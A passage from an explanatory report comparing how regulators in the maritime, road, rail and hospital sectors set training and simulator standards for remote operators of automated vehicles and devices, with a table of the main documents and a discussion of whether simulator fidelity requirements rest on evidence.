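More specific rules will take years. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records that member states agreed to start with the code's general provisions, write guidance as they gain experience, and set mandatory training standards later. They put off a proposal by Saudi Arabia to include human-automation interaction, the part of the subject that matters most for mental models.

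IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) gives 1 July 2030 as the latest date for adopting a mandatory code, which would come into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations thought this unrealistic and suggested 2036. A company that opens a remote centre now may therefore train several cohorts of operators before an international rule specifies what they must practise.

### Road vehicles in Britain, Switzerland and Germany

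*Human factors for remote operations of vehicles* (BSI Flex 1887) is a guide from BSI, Britain's national standards body. Its second version covers remote operators who monitor a vehicle, assist it or take over the driving. According to BSI, it includes advice on how to select, train and assess operators, keep them competent and design their workstations.

Nobody has to follow the document unless a contract or public authority requires it. It covers only development testing and advanced trials before early deployment. A company that used it for a trial with a safety driver should not assume that the same programme is good enough for a commercial service with nobody in the car.

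Switzerland and Germany have gone further and made law. A Swiss ordinance on automated driving has been in force since March 2025. The Swiss study that tested delays of up to 1,250 milliseconds examined what remote drivers can manage. Its figures are not legal limits, so an approver should take any limit from the ordinance.

Germany has separate rules for remote driving and for the technical supervision of vehicles that drive themselves, which is much the same distinction as that between direct remote control and remote assistance. An operator who approves one car's manoeuvres in the morning and steers another car in the afternoon may come under both sets of rules, so the company has to check her training against each. It has to check again if her job changes, even if she stays at the same workstation.

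### What American robotaxi companies say about their operators

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, which questioned seven companies in February 2026, says no federal standards cover their remote operations. Its report called for clear safety benchmarks but is not binding. States can attach their own conditions to a permit, so a company approved in one state still has to check the conditions in others.

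In their replies, the companies gave more detail about driving licences than about training. Waymo's overseas agents, about half of its remote assistance workforce, need a licence from the country where they work, not a US one. Motional's operators hold US licences, except for a few who could not get one because of a physical disability. At the other five companies, all remote operators hold US licences.

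Senator Markey's office regards a US licence as the most basic safety requirement. That is reasonable for someone who steers a car, but less so for someone who answers its questions. As Motional's exceptions show, a person who cannot work the pedals may still know the rules of the road and read traffic well. But a licensed driver may not know what the car will do after she answers "No", as may have happened with the school bus in Austin. A test on local traffic rules and the car's behaviour would fit the job better than a licence.

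The office's report gives no course lengths, simulator hours or pass marks for any of the seven companies. The companies may have good programmes that they did not describe, but a regulator cannot judge those programmes from a licence requirement.

The replies on delay are more useful to a simulator designer, because no federal standard limits delay in remote assistance and each company has to write its own specification. Nuro reported a one-way delay of 200 milliseconds. Motional reported 300 milliseconds from the vehicle to the operator and 80 from the operator to the vehicle. A simulator that used the average of 190 in both directions would have the right total delay, but would show operators a more recent picture than they see at work. A company should therefore measure the two directions separately.

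### Railways and hospitals

The NS drivers in the Netherlands controlled their train from Utrecht under an exemption, with a safety driver in the cab. An exemption permits one arrangement and does not set a general standard, so a railway that wanted to run without staff on board could not use it to show that three coached runs are enough training.

Makers of rail simulators may soon have a European standard to follow. DIN's *Railway applications* (2026) is a draft European version of a 2022 international standard for simulators used to train drivers, and as a draft it is not binding. A railway buying a simulator of a remote desk should check whether the requirements assume a driver's cab, because training in an accurate replica of a cab would build some of the habits that misled the NS drivers.

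The American waivers for online refresher courses on freight-train brakes are even narrower. They apply to people who already know the equipment, so they are not a precedent for teaching someone to drive a train from a desk.

No single certificate shows a hospital's approver that a doctor is prepared to supervise a drug pump remotely. The doctor's professional licence, the manufacturer's instructions for the pump and the hospital's rules on device training each cover a different part of the job. A doctor could meet all three requirements without ever having practised supervising the pump from another building. Manufacturers may also write their training for someone beside the patient who can check the sensor.

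For a remote intensive-care unit, the approver should ask to see a test of the doctor and nurse working together on a problem such as a slipped sensor. A resuscitation certificate is useful, but it is evidence of a different skill.

### The main documents compared

| Document or position | Is it binding? | Who is covered? | Simulator and fidelity | Practice for abnormal situations | How people show competence |
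|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK pilot framework for remote ship operators | No, but providers who want their courses approved under it must meet its terms | People who keep watch over uncrewed vessels, at two levels of responsibility | Optional. Any simulator must reproduce a control centre, failures and poor connections, with no figures for delay or picture quality | Emergencies and lost connections are on the syllabus, but an examination can be enough. Trainees join drills in service | Course assessments, 120 hours on watch and a record of tasks |
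| IMO code for autonomous ships | No. IMO plans a mandatory version for 2032 | Cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, and their remote centres | The training chapter specifies neither | Joint drills with any crew on board, and other drills as appropriate | Qualifications at STCW level or above, and an evaluation of skills in remote operation |
| BSI Flex 1887 | No, it is a guide | Organisations that test road vehicles with remote operators | It creates no legal duty to use one | It creates no legal duty | The guide includes advice on assessment |
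| US federal position on robotaxi operators | There is no federal standard | Nobody | None | None | Each company decides |

### Do the demands on fidelity rest on evidence?

The UK list of simulator equipment is based more on the ship's bridge than on experiments on learning. It includes a searchlight, an echo sounder and navigation lights, and the guidance on simulators refers providers to the STCW Code's simulator standards. Instructors need maritime certificates and 400 hours of remote watchkeeping. The IMO also starts from the qualifications of conventional crews.

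This is a reasonable place to start, because the sea and the collision rules are the same for a shore operator. Some of the old equipment is also clearly useful in training. The British cadets, for example, could have used radar to catch the false satellite position. The case for including radar rests on the task and doesn't need a trial, because trainees can't practise with an instrument the simulator lacks.

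The demands that training include failing connections and failures in the control centre come from an analysis of the new job, since a conventional bridge crew has neither problem. That makes them plausible, but no trial has compared operators who trained with and without such failures. The demand for a realistic control centre is also plausible but untested. In the medical comparisons, trainees usually learned little more from an expensive copy than from a cheap one, so a provider should not have to build a replica room merely to satisfy the word "realistic".

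Regulators can make a good case for vague wording. A maximum delay or a full-replica requirement set in 2025 would have been a guess, and small training providers might have had to pay to meet it. Words like "appropriate" let a provider use a laptop for one exercise and a full control centre for another, which fits the evidence fairly well.

But the same words let a provider call almost anything realistic. An approver can prevent this by asking for the delay in the simulator and in the live system, a picture from each, and the last software version against which engineers checked the simulated automation. The approver should also ask for at least one exercise in which the automation makes a mistake that the real system has made. A provider that cannot supply these may still teach ship handling well, but it has little basis for claiming to teach people how the automation fails.

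The most notable omission from the maritime documents is a requirement to test whether operators leave the automation alone when it is right. On a conventional ship, the officer of the watch steers or gives the orders, so there was no such skill to examine. The Norwegian officers who overrode acceptable plans had normal maritime training, which had not prepared them to judge when not to intervene, and adding more bridge equipment to a simulator would not help with this.

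IMO could collect better evidence before it writes the mandatory 2030 code. Its committee has agreed to a period for gathering experience with autonomous ships, but ran out of time in 2026 to discuss how the period would work. According to IMO's report of the session, member states are due to design a form for reporting that experience when they meet again in December. If the form recorded whether an operator had practised a failure before meeting it at sea, and in what kind of simulator, IMO could base the code on evidence beyond existing practice on ships' bridges.
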